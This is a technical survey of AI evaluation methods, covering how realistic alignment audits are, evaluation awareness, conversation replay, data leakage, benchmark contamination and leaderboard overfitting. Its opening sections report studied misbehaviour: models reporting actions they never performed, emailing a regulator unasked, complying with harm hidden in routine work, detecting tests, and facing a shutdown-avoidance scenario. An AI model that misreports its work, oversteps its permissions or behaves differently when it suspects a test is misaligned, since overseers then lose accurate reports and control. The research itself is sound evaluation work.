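Ahlqvist and colleagues instead improved the auditor's messages and tool outputs one at a time. The auditor drafted its next step, and a copy of the target explained what made the draft look like a test. The auditor then revised the draft, and the copy chose whichever version looked more like real use. In the main experiment, the auditor wrote four drafts at every turn and put each through two rounds of criticism. A knockout tournament between the four results then selected the one used in the audit.

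The second method, called DISH, runs the target inside real agent software, such as Claude Code, so that its instructions and tool definitions match those in actual use. The auditor still invents the user and the results. These are the win rates, with DISH tried only on coding scenarios:

| Target | Standard audit | With refinement | Standard coding audit | Coding audit with DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
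| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Refinement helped, but Opus 4.8 still recognised the audit in 93% of pairs. Combining refinement with DISH gave the highest win rate for every target on the coding scenarios, though that rate was only 9% for GPT-5.5.

Making the audits more realistic also made them follow their seed instructions less closely. On a scale from 0 to 1, adherence fell from 0.88 to 0.73 with GPT-5.5 as the target, and by less with the other targets. The easiest way to make a suspicious request look normal is to make it less suspicious, but it may then no longer test what the tester wanted to know. GPT-5.5's criticism mentioned the purpose of the test in only about 9% of cases, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8, and adherence recovered when Opus 4.8 became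 the critic. Realism also improved among audits that had stayed close to their instructions, so departing from the instructions doesn't explain the gains.

The refined audits produced different kinds of misbehaviour than the standard audits. In standard audits, the harmful purpose tended to be explicit, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. The refined audits placed the harm inside routine work or built up to it gradually, and Sonnet 4.6 complied more often, sometimes after noting the problem in its reasoning. Opus 4.8 gave in more often to a sympathetic user who pushed back, and in long tasks it reported actions it hadn't performed. The judge's average score for concerning behaviour rose for both models and for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

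GPT-5.5's score fell in the refined audits. In the standard audits, much of its concerning behaviour was drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator about documented wrongdoing. It had received a blunt order to stand down and had nobody else to turn to. In the refined audits, it could reach a responsible person, and it raised the matter with them.

If a score changes after refinement, the tester can't attribute the change to evaluation awareness, because the target has faced different situations. To isolate the effect of realism, the tester would have to keep the request and the opportunity to misbehave fixed and change only the surroundings. Kissane and colleagues' reward-hacking audits come closer, because each kept the impossible check and the ban on changing it.

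Whether refinement is worth the extra computing depends on the purpose of the audit. Ahlqvist and colleagues used a similar amount of computing to run longer audits, with several attempts and 235 turns instead of 30. The worst attempt from each long audit contained more concerning behaviour than the refined audit did, but it was far less realistic. Long audits are therefore better for finding failures to fix, while refined audits give better evidence of how a model behaves when it doesn't recognise a test.

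### Tasks that look like tests even when they are real

Real prompts and tools can't make every task plausible. Kissane and colleagues tried a scenario in which the target learns that it will be shut down and can prevent it. Even with real prompts and tools, the win rate was near 0%. Rewriting the seed instruction in more detail raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real prompts and tools to that version raised it only to 19.3%. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* similarly attributes awareness to how plausible the task is rather than how realistic the scenario looks.

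A language model can also mistake real conversations for tests. Kissane and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 pairs of real transcripts and asked which was the test. The harmful transcripts came from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that people had with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. Sonnet 4.5 tended to take these for tests and ordinary coding sessions for real use. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this tendency. If Sonnet 4.5 takes a real request for help with a crime for a test, an audit containing the same request should also have a low win rate, however realistic the rest of the audit is.

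Souly and colleagues distinguish between awareness caused by the task and awareness caused by the surroundings, and argue that the first kind needn't invalidate a test. If the same task would arouse the same suspicion in real use, the test still shows how the model would behave there. In terms of the formula, t and u are high but equal. This argument works well for harmful requests, which real users send, but is weaker for a shutdown or an opportunity to sabotage research. Such situations may be rare in real use or may not yet occur there, so nobody can measure u.

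To test the surroundings alone, Souly and colleagues took tasks from their own staff's Claude Code sessions and simulated them with their improved version of Petri. The best model they tested identified the simulation in 62% of pairs, a win rate of 38% for the simulation, and most models did worse than chance. The models still judged the sabotage scenarios more test-like than real sessions. Ahlqvist and colleagues later re-created 50 real coding tasks, and neither of their methods alone raised the win rate for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8 to 20%. Their judges were newer models, and each judge saw the simulation beside the original session for the same task, which probably made the differences easier to see. The surroundings are evidently not yet realistic enough for the newest models.

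### What the win rate depends on

The order of the two transcripts can change the judge model's verdict. In experiments from March and April 2026, Menon, a researcher in an AI safety mentoring programme, compared ten test transcripts from Petri with ten transcripts from WildChat, showing every pair in both orders. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the test transcript's win rate was 30 to 43 percentage points higher when it came second. With Opus 4.5, the difference was 7 to 9 points.

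Menon recommends balancing the order, which is necessary but doesn't remove the problem. A judge that ignored the content and always called the second transcript real would give a balanced win rate of 50%, the same as a perfect simulation. Suppose a judge decides by position in 8% of pairs and identifies the test correctly in all the others. The test then wins 8% of pairs when it comes second and none when it comes first, for an average of 4%. The balanced win rates Menon measured with Opus 4.5 were 4.4% to 7%, so position could explain most of them. Low single-digit win rates, like some of those for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, are therefore weak evidence that an audit ever seemed real.

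Menon also had the judges rate each transcript alone. Every test transcript scored lower on average than every real one, which implies a win rate of 0%. When Sonnet 4.5 compared the same transcripts with real ones in pairs, with the order balanced, they won 28% to 45% of the time. A target in use sees only one conversation at a time, which favors single ratings. But single ratings also produce false alarms on real sessions, so testers should rate real transcripts too and compare the scores.

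The choice of judge makes an even larger difference. In one of Ahlqvist and colleagues' experiments, each target judged the standard audits of itself, and the win rate was 66% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 3% for Claude Opus 4.7. A developer could therefore make its tests look realistic by choosing a weak judge. Comparisons before and after an improvement are more trustworthy if the judge and the real transcripts stay the same.

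The real transcripts used for comparison also affect the result. Kissane and colleagues used only 25 to 30, and their coding sessions involved lower stakes than a typical audit, so a judge could often identify the audit by picking whichever transcript seemed more dangerous. Menon found that swapping one set of WildChat conversations for another made little difference, but all the sets came from the same source. The ideal comparison for a shutdown scenario would be a record of a real shutdown, but few testers will have one.

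### Replaying real conversations

Testers can avoid many of these problems by building tests from real conversations. Williams and colleagues took about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, cut each off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. Automatic graders then checked the replies for about 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers used the share of replies showing each kind to predict how often it would occur after release, and later checked the predictions against real traffic.

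The replayed conversations looked much more like real use than traditional tests did. On three measures of evaluation awareness, their rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations. Among faults whose frequency changed by at least half, replay predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts on the same faults. For GPT-5.4, however, replay was no better overall than assuming that every fault would stay as common as in the previous model. It did better mainly on faults whose frequency had changed, which are the ones developers most need to forecast.

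Williams and colleagues underestimated the rate of "calculator hacking" by a factor of 21, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later finding 35.2. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for information. They attribute most of the error to differences between their replay software and the live product. If the software had matched the live product perfectly, the largest error for any fault would have been about 2.5-fold.

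Replay has the same weakness as the carmaker's old footage, in which the recorded car keeps driving when the new detector brakes. A new model may open a different file or run a different command, whose result isn't in the recording. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. For agents, Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions from OpenAI employees. When this simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only network services, its win rate with a judge comparing simulated and real sessions rose from 11.6% to 49.5%. A perfect imitation would score 50%. However, they had tuned the simulator and the judge against each other over eight rounds, so a different judge might still detect differences.

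The privacy rules also limit what replay can cover. OpenAI removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. The main study left out temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic and any conversation with an attached file. A hospital that reaches the model through its own software therefore can't assume the forecasts apply to its patients. People may also use a new model for tasks they never gave the old one. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

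Outside testers usually have no access to private conversations. WildChat, a public collection of chats, is a partial substitute. Williams and colleagues' forecasts were off by an average factor of 1.75 when based on recent private data and 2.44 when based on WildChat. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that WildChat's errors were about 37 times as large as for other faults when the faults were connected with tools and long tasks, such as lying about what a tool did. This is unsurprising, because about two-thirds of WildChat conversations contain at most two user messages.

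Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from several companies by how often a judge found any fault in their replies to WildChat prompts. For the 11 models that also had Petri scores, the two methods put 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order, although Petri uses invented, high-stakes scenarios and WildChat contains mostly ordinary requests. This may be because models that behave well in everyday use also behave well under pressure, or because ordinary faults, such as complying too readily, make up much of a Petri score. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. If the second is, a good overall Petri score is weak evidence that a model avoids the rare, serious failures that the scenarios are supposed to reveal.

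## Keeping training data out of the measurement

Even a realistic test gives a misleading result if the model has already learned from its contents. Suppose a hospital is testing an invented model that looks for tumours in scans. The model is right on all the scans it learned from and on 85% of scans from new patients. Its generalisation gap is

gap = score on training data − score on new data,

or 15 percentage points. If the hospital requires 95% accuracy, the model seems to pass easily on the training scans but would fail in use.

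The gap measures how misleading the training score is, not how good the model is. A simpler model that got 80% right on both training scans and new scans would have no gap, but it would be less accurate for new patients.

Few developers would report accuracy on training data as if it were accuracy in use. But robustness, fairness and calibration also have generalisation gaps, and a model that is accurate on new data may still have large gaps in these properties.

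### Robustness

Developers often use adversarial training to make an image classifier withstand small, deliberate changes to its input. For each training picture, a program searches for the change, within a set limit, that most increases the model's error, and the model learns from the altered picture. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) tested this method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The program could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

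The robust error is the share of altered pictures that the model gets wrong. It fell to 43.2% on new pictures about halfway through training, then rose to 51.4% by the end. It kept falling on the training pictures, so a developer who looked only at those would have thought the model was still becoming more robust.

Ordinary accuracy on new pictures rose slightly over the same period, from 86.1% to 86.6%, so tracking it would not have revealed the problem either. The accuracy lost to a disturbance, which is one way to define robustness, grew from 29 points to 38. On ImageNet, robust error rose from 62.7% to 85.5% when Rice and colleagues kept training a published model.

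As a remedy, Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 of the training pictures and kept the version of the model that was most robust on them. With a smaller network, this gave a robust error of 46.9% on the test pictures, close to the 46.7% of the best version at any point in training.

More recent work still finds this problem, known as robust overfitting. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that it is mild when colour values can change by only 2 out of 255 and worse when they can change more. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) helps explain why ordinary accuracy doesn't reveal it. The model still recognises the objects, but it also fits random noise in the training pictures. This leaves some new pictures closer to the point where its answer would change, so it classifies them correctly until someone alters them slightly.

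Robust overfitting may be avoidable. Shi, Liu and Cao (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, proved that a network can fit its training data almost perfectly and still be robust on new data, if the data are good and the categories well separated. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports a reformulated training method that eliminated robust overfitting in experiments. But a tester can't assume that a developer has avoided it, and should measure robustness on pictures that weren't used to train the model.

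### Fairness

Developers can train a model to minimise its errors subject to a fairness rule. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) checked whether models that satisfied such rules on their training data also satisfied them on new data (*Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*).

Cotter and colleagues trained a model to predict which communities had high crime rates. They sorted the communities into eight overlapping groups by racial make-up, and required that the share of low-crime communities wrongly labelled high-crime be no higher in any group than it was overall. The model met this limit on the training data, but on new communities the worst group exceeded it by an average of 2.2 percentage points over 100 runs.

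Part of this could be chance, because there were only 499 test communities and the figure describes the worst of eight groups. A second experiment, which used records of US defendants from the COMPAS dataset to predict who would reoffend, produced a larger violation. The model again satisfied the rule in training but broke it by 3.8 points on new defendants. A model trained without any fairness rule broke it by 4.6 points, so training with the rule had helped very little. Cotter and colleagues had deliberately chosen a network too complex for the task, which probably made the gap between training and test results larger than usual.

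They then split the training data in half. They trained the model on one half and used the other to set how heavily to penalise each breach of the rule. There are only a few penalties to set, which leaves little room to overfit. This cut the violation on COMPAS to 0.4 points but raised the error rate from 35.3% to 37.8%. On another of their four data sets, on matching business records, the split made almost no difference.

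Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, returned to COMPAS with ordinary training and three fairness methods. All four had a fairness gap, especially with little training data, and in some cases a fairness method doubled it. They also derived an upper limit on the gap, which grows with

1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2),

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of training examples from the two groups. With 500 people in each group, this comes to 0.0040. With 900 in one and 100 in the other, it comes to 0.0109, so the limit is 2.7 times as high if nothing else changes. The actual gap may be well below the limit, but a developer who has few examples from a minority has particular reason to check fairness on new data. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Its theory requires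 that no group be too small and that the model not adapt too closely to its training sample.

### Confidence scores

The hospital may want doctors to review every scan on which the model is less than 90% confident. This works only if the confidence scores are well calibrated, meaning that the model is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. To measure this, testers usually sort the answers into bins by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error,

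ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|.

If the model reports 100% confidence on every scan, its ECE is zero on the training scans, because it gets them all right. On new patients it is right 85% of the time, so its ECE is 15%, the same as its error rate. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) found a similar pattern in real networks large enough to fit all their training data. Their ECE fell to zero on those data and ended close to the error rate on new data.

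Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, found an especially large gap between calibration on training data and on new data with Muon, a recent procedure for adjusting a model's weights during training. Muon brought the calibration error almost to zero on the training data but left the model badly overconfident on new data. In another experiment, a network trained with Muon had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 6.5% on test images, and changing the training objective reduced this to 1.9% without lowering accuracy.

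Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) observed in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* that calibration on held-back data was best early in training. One image classifier had its lowest expected calibration error (ECE) after 60 of 200 passes through the training data. Further training improved its accuracy only slightly and made it more overconfident. The same pattern appeared in a language model, Llama3-8B.

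Memorisation can damage calibration, but it doesn't always. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 20.4% for a language model that had memorised too much and 14.5% for a normal one. In *Memory Dial* (2026), calibration stayed stable or improved slightly when the researchers increased the pressure to memorise. More training data doesn't guarantee better calibration either. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), ECE was 4.1% with a fifth of the data and higher with all of it. A hospital that relies on confidence scores should therefore measure calibration on new scans from its own patients.

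### Privacy

With privacy, memorised training data is itself the failure. Suppose an outsider has a patient's scan and diagnosis and wants to know whether the patient was in the training data, perhaps because everyone in it took part in a cancer study. The outsider gives the scan to the model and guesses "yes" if the model is right. That guess is correct for every training patient. For other patients, the outsider correctly guesses "no" in the 15% of cases that the model gets wrong. With equal numbers of both, the outsider is right

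(100 + 15) / 2 = 57.5%

of the time, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. The advantage over a coin is always half the generalisation gap. Security researchers call this attack membership inference, and stronger versions also use the model's confidence.

A model with a small gap between its training and test scores can still fail to protect privacy. If it has memorised ten of 100,000 training records, its average score hardly changes, but the people in those ten records are exposed.

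Language models can also reproduce training text word for word. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2021) checked 1,800 GPT-2 outputs that looked memorised and confirmed that 604 were. Newer models still do this. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, given only the identifier of a programming task, reproduced the repair, including the exact line numbers. That repair was public, but reproducing a patient's medical letter in this way would be a serious breach.

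A privacy test has to use training data on purpose. The tester can give the model the first half of some training records and count how often it completes them correctly. Repeating this with similar records that were not in the training data shows how often a model could complete them by guesswork.

### How training data leaks into a test

Leakage occurs whenever information about the test cases reaches training. Many developers split their data at random, one item at a time, which often puts closely related items in both the training and test sets.

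The carmaker's camera records ten images a second. If a program randomly assigns 80% of the images to training and 20% to testing, most test images have an almost identical image in the training data. The chance that both of a test image's neighbours are also in the test set is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The other 96% of test images were recorded a tenth of a second before or after a training image.

Two scans of the same patient differ more, but the model can still recognise an implant or an unusual bone and recall the diagnosis. Suppose the hospital's test set has 1,000 scans, and 300 come from patients who also have scans in the training data. The model is right on 99% of those and on 85% of the rest. The test reports

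(0.3 × 99) + (0.7 × 85) = 89.2%,

while new patients get 85%. In other words, the hospital expects 108 errors per 1,000 scans and will get 150.

The hospital can check for this problem by scoring the 300 scans and the 700 separately. The 14-point difference is far too large to be due to chance, but leakage may not account for all of it. Patients who come back for more scans may have larger tumours, which are easier to see.

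Some leaks come from information recorded after the decision the model is meant to support. For example, a lender's records may include the number of reminder letters sent to each borrower. The model learns that borrowers who received several letters usually failed to repay, and it does very well in the test. But when a new customer applies, the lender hasn't sent any letters yet. Splitting applicants at random or by date doesn't help, because the column is in both the training data and the test data. The lender has to check whether each column's value would have been known at the time of the decision.

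Preparing the data before splitting it can also cause leakage. Suppose researchers measure 10,000 markers in the blood of 100 patients, half of whom have a disease, and every marker is as random as a coin toss. By chance, the best marker will match the diagnosis in about 69 patients. If the researchers choose that marker using all 100 patients and then set 20 aside for testing, it will match the diagnosis in about 69% of those 20 on average. If they choose a marker using only the other 80, it will match in about 50% of the 20, which is the correct result for a useless marker. Milder preparation, such as adjusting every scan by the average brightness of the whole collection, usually does less harm.

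Test generators can also let training data into the measurement. When developers find a failure in a learned system, they often fix it by adding the failed test to the training data. If the model then passes the same test, it may only have learned the answer. Ghamizi and colleagues point out that each failure usually has many similar ones close to it, so holding back half of the generated tests may not be enough. They recommend a final check on an independent test set that matches the inputs expected in use. All 30 studies they examined dealt inadequately with at least three of ten such hazards.

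Leakage is also common in published research. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), by Kapoor and Narayanan of Princeton University, collects reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. By 2024, their list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. These counts are a poor guide to the share of research affected, because they include only papers whose errors somebody found and reported.

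### Contamination of public benchmarks

Language models learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the web, where many benchmarks are also published. Test questions and answers can therefore leak into the training data, a problem often called contamination. A model may learn them from the benchmark's own files, a translation, a forum discussion or the benchmark's original sources.

In 2024, researchers at Scale AI published an early check for memorisation, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They wrote about 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, to match GSM8K, a popular public set. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the public ones. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. All of those models are now old, so the result is not evidence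 about current ones.

SWE-bench Verified, a more recent case, consists of 500 programming tasks from public software projects. For each task, a model gets a description of a fault and the code before the repair, and must write its own repair. Hidden tests then check that repair. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, after software engineers had screened the tasks, and developers widely used it to compare models. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised others to do the same.

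One reason was that many of the hidden tests were faulty. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the task description, so it rejected many correct repairs. If none of the 82 tasks could be solved without inside knowledge, a model without that knowledge could score at most 83.6%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%.

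The other reason was contamination, which can help a model pass these faulty tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning included the software version that introduced that setting. Thirty-one tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months.

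OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original repair or details of the description for some tasks. The finding is more credible because it counts against OpenAI's own benchmark and model. But OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model had memorised or how much this raised its score. The evidence is strong enough to stop using the benchmark to compare leading models, though it does not show that most of their recent progress on it came from memory.

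Keeping the benchmark's files out of training would not have prevented contamination, because each repair became part of a public project and a model could learn it from the project's later code. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement after finding fewer and milder signs of contamination there. No model reproduced a complete repair from it. But OpenAI used the public part of SWE-bench Pro, which could become contaminated in the same way.

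### Detecting contamination

There are several ways to look for contamination, and each can err in both directions:

| Method | How it can miss contamination | How it can raise a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Search the training data for the test items | The data contain a paraphrase or translation | The data contain the question but not the answer |
| Check whether the model knows a canary string, a unique code placed in the benchmark's files | Someone copied the tasks without the code | The code appeared on a web page without the tasks |
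| Ask the model to reproduce an item | The model learned from the item but can't recite it | The prompt gives away the answer |
| Compare how probable the model finds the original wording and a paraphrase | The model remembers the answer but not the wording | The original wording is simply more natural |
| Compare scores on old and new items | The new items are easier | The new items are harder |

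Usually only the developer can search the training data. Outsiders can ask a model to reproduce a test item, but the result depends heavily on the prompt. OpenAI automated this method by having GPT-5 question each model for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the task's description and solution, and changed its approach in response to the replies. In the cases that looked most serious, another model checked whether GPT-5 had accidentally revealed the solution.

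Some of the published examples are stronger evidence than others. GPT-5.2 received a hint that the software "shouldn't make a database query when username is None", and replied with a repair that stops when the username or password is missing. A good programmer could have guessed much of that from the hint. Gemini 3 Flash's answer is much better evidence because the model received only the task's identifier.

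Comparing scores on old and new items is the only method in the table that measures the effect on the score, but it needs many items. With 1,200 items in each set and accuracy near 80%, the margin of error on the difference is about 3 percentage points, so a drop of 2 points could easily be chance. The tester also has to show that the two sets are equally difficult. One way is to give a mixture of both to people who have seen neither. Another is to test models whose training ended before the public set appeared, which should score about the same on both sets if they are equally difficult.

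When the methods disagree, the comparison of scores should usually count for more. A model may score higher because of what it saw in training even if it can't recite any of it, and being able to recite a question may not raise its score.

### Splitting and sealing the data

The split should reflect how the system will be used. If the hospital wants to know how the model performs on new patients, all of a patient's scans must go on the same side of the split. If it plans to sell the model to other hospitals, it should keep all data from some hospitals out of training, because scanners and patients differ from place to place. If it only wants to follow patients who are already in the training data, it should test on their later scans.

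The carmaker should split its footage by street, so that the detector isn't tested on the same parked cars and shopfronts it saw in training. A lender should train on older applications and test on newer ones. It must also leave out of training any outcome still unknown when the test period began. If it takes a year to find out whether a borrower repays, a model meant for use in January can't learn from loans made the previous November.

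Developers should split the data before they do anything else with it. They can then choose markers, calculate averages and fill in missing values using only the training part, and apply the same steps unchanged to the test part. They should also split the data before copying rare cases, a common way to balance a data set, because otherwise some cases will end up in both parts.

The next step is to look for near-duplicates that the split missed, such as a scan stored under two patient numbers. A program can compare each test item with the training data and list the most similar pairs, and a person should look at some of these to decide how similar two items must be to count as duplicates. It is better to delete the training copy than the test copy, because deleting test items would remove common kinds of input more often than rare ones, and the test set would no longer match the operating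 population.

Someone outside the development team should keep the final test set hidden from the developers and give them only the overall score. Even a hidden test set becomes less reliable if developers keep using its scores to choose between models. This concern led researchers to build a new test set for ImageNet in 2019.

The safest test items for a language model are unpublished ones that people wrote after its training ended. For GDPval, its test of professional work, OpenAI has experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers. OpenAI describes this approach as resource-intensive but increasingly necessary. Testers who do publish items should put them behind a password and include a canary string, a unique marker that lets developers filter the items out of training data.

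Testers also need to check when training ended, because developers may have continued to train the model on newer data after the date they announce. Running private test items on a developer's servers reveals them to the developer, so testers need an agreement that it won't store or train on them. Without one, they should treat the items as public after the first run. If the model can search the web, even newly written items are safe only while their answers stay offline.

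## Comparing and tuning models without overfitting to the test

Developers can overfit to the test even if they keep every test case out of training. Suppose the hospital's developers train 20 versions of their tumour model, score each one on the same 1,000 scans held out of training, and keep the version with the highest score. Each score includes some luck, because any 1,000 scans will happen to suit some versions better than others. Picking the highest score favours the lucky versions, and their luck won't carry over to new patients.

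### The best of 20 equal models

Suppose all 20 versions have a true accuracy of 90%, so it makes no difference which one the hospital picks. The standard error of each score is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or 0.95 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. If the versions make independent errors, the winner's average score will therefore be about

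90 + (1.87 × 0.95) = 91.8%.

The extra 1.8 points are statistical bias. This bias grows slowly with the number of versions, to 2.4 points for 100 versions and 3.1 for 1,000. Using four times as many scans would halve the bias.

Real versions of a model rarely make independent errors, because they share training data and much of their design. If they mostly fail on the same scans, a lucky set of scans raises all their scores together and gives none of them much of a lead. The excess is proportional to the square root of the share of scans that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. For two independent versions with 90% accuracy, that share would be 18%. If it is only 4.5%, the excess halves to 0.9 points.

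Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, measured the similarity of 66 ImageNet classifiers. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the pictures, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. For equally accurate models, this similarity would cut the excess by more than a third. Models from large automated searches over training settings were also very similar to each other.

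### Why adaptive choices are worse

There is also a worst-case limit that holds however the models' errors are related. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give it for k models that developers fix before they see any scores on n test cases:

Pr(at least one score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k × exp(−2ε²n).

If we set the right-hand side to 5% and solve for ε, we get

ε = √(ln(40k) / 2n).

With 1,000 scans, this comes to 4.3 points for one model, 5.8 for 20 and 9.4 for a million. These figures are much larger than the average excess because they cover every score at once, whatever the models' accuracy. But they grow only with the logarithm of k, so even a very large search does limited damage if the developers plan it in advance.

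The limit no longer applies when developers use earlier scores to design the next model. Blum and Hardt show how much worse overfitting can then become, using an attack that requires no knowledge of the task. For example, on a test with 1,000 hidden yes-or-no answers, the attacker submits 200 random lists of answers and keeps the hundred or so that score above 50%. These lists score about 51.3% on average. The attacker then submits a new list with their majority answer for each case, which adds up their small advantages.

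The best of the 200 random lists will score about 54%, but the majority list will score about 60%. With 800 random lists, the figures are 55% and 69%. On cases outside the test, the attacker would still be right only half the time. The majority list's excess over 50% grows in proportion to √(k/n), so four times as many submissions roughly double it. Honest developers do something similar when they try many small changes, keep the ones that raised the score and combine them.

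### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed a defence for machine-learning competitions, in which entrants submit models and a public leaderboard shows their scores. Their program, the Ladder, limits how much entrants can learn from those scores. The organiser chooses a step size, say one percentage point, and the program does the following for each submission:

1. It scores the model on the hidden cases.
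2. If the score beats the best published score by more than one step, it rounds the new score to the nearest step and publishes it.
3. Otherwise, it repeats the old best score.

An entrant whose models score 90.3%, 90.8% and 91.4% sees published scores of 90%, 90% and 91%. However many models the entrant submits, the published score can rise at most about 100 times. In the attack with random lists, nearly every list gets the same reply, so the attacker can't tell which ones to keep.

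Blum and Hardt proved that, for k submissions and n test cases, the error of the published best score is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which barely depends on k. For the same amount of data, this guarantee is weaker than the one for a single model chosen in advance. Halving this bound takes about eight times as many test cases, compared with four times for the single model.

The Ladder also has a drawback for entrants, since someone who improves a model by half a percentage point sees no change in the published score and can't tell the improvement from a mistake. A second version of the Ladder reduces this problem by comparing models case by case. Suppose that, on a test of 1,000 cases, a new model gets 30 right that the old one got wrong, and 15 wrong that the old one got right. It leads by 1.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.7. Treating the two scores as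 unrelated would give a standard error about twice as large. This version publishes any lead of more than one standard error, which is lenient, and Blum and Hardt describe it as mainly heuristic.

The Ladder also assumes that each entrant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test cases needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant holds.

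Blum and Hardt used 1,785 submissions from 200 teams to rerun a competition from Kaggle, a website that hosts such contests. The Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own method, which publishes every score. That competition had little overfitting, so the result shows that the Ladder does little harm in ordinary use. The evidence that it helps comes from simulated attacks.

### The reusable holdout

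The Ladder reports only the best score so far. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) introduces Thresholdout, a program that answers questions about any model. Developers can use the training data freely, but only the program has access to the holdout data (test data that developers hold back).

For each model, the program calculates scores on the training data and the holdout data. If the two scores are close, say within 4 points, it returns the training score, so the developers learn only that the model isn't badly overfitted. If the gap is larger, it returns the holdout score plus a small random amount. After a fixed number of these larger gaps, it stops returning scores. The program also adds random noise to the 4-point threshold.

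Suppose the budget is ten. If a model scores 92% on the training data and 90% on the holdout, the developer sees "92%" and the budget stays at ten. If a model scores 99% and 90%, the developer might see "90.4%", and the budget drops to nine. The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without exposing the people in the data. The noise stops developers from learning much about any one holdout case, and so from fitting their models to it.

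Dwork and colleagues tried this on 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes-or-no label, so no model could truly be right more than half the time. Their simulated analyst looked for attributes that seemed related to the label in the training data, used the holdout to confirm them, and built a classifier from the best 500. It scored over 63% on both sets. Because the analyst had already used the holdout to choose the attributes, the holdout score was not independent confirmation. When the analyst consulted the holdout through Thresholdout instead, this overfitting disappeared. In another run, 20 attributes really were related to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier with Thresholdout.

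The mathematical guarantee is much less practical than the experiment. According to Dwork and colleagues' theorem, answering 100 questions to within 10 points, with a budget of ten and 95% confidence, would take nearly 14 million holdout cases. The authors say these settings are not meant for direct use, and their experiment used looser ones. Even so, the replies can be off by about as much as the threshold. An answer that may be 4 points off is useful for choosing between early designs, but not for checking whether a pedestrian detector misses more than 1.5% of people.

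### Submitting only the best model

Neither defence helps if developers can test many models in private and publish only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found this happening on Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's score, and a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of their contests.

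In March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, Meta was testing 27 private variants on the site. Google tested ten between January and March. A company could test as many variants as the site had room for and did not have to publish every score. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

To measure the effect of luck, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two variants of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059. They also simulated the gain from testing many variants, but report it inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

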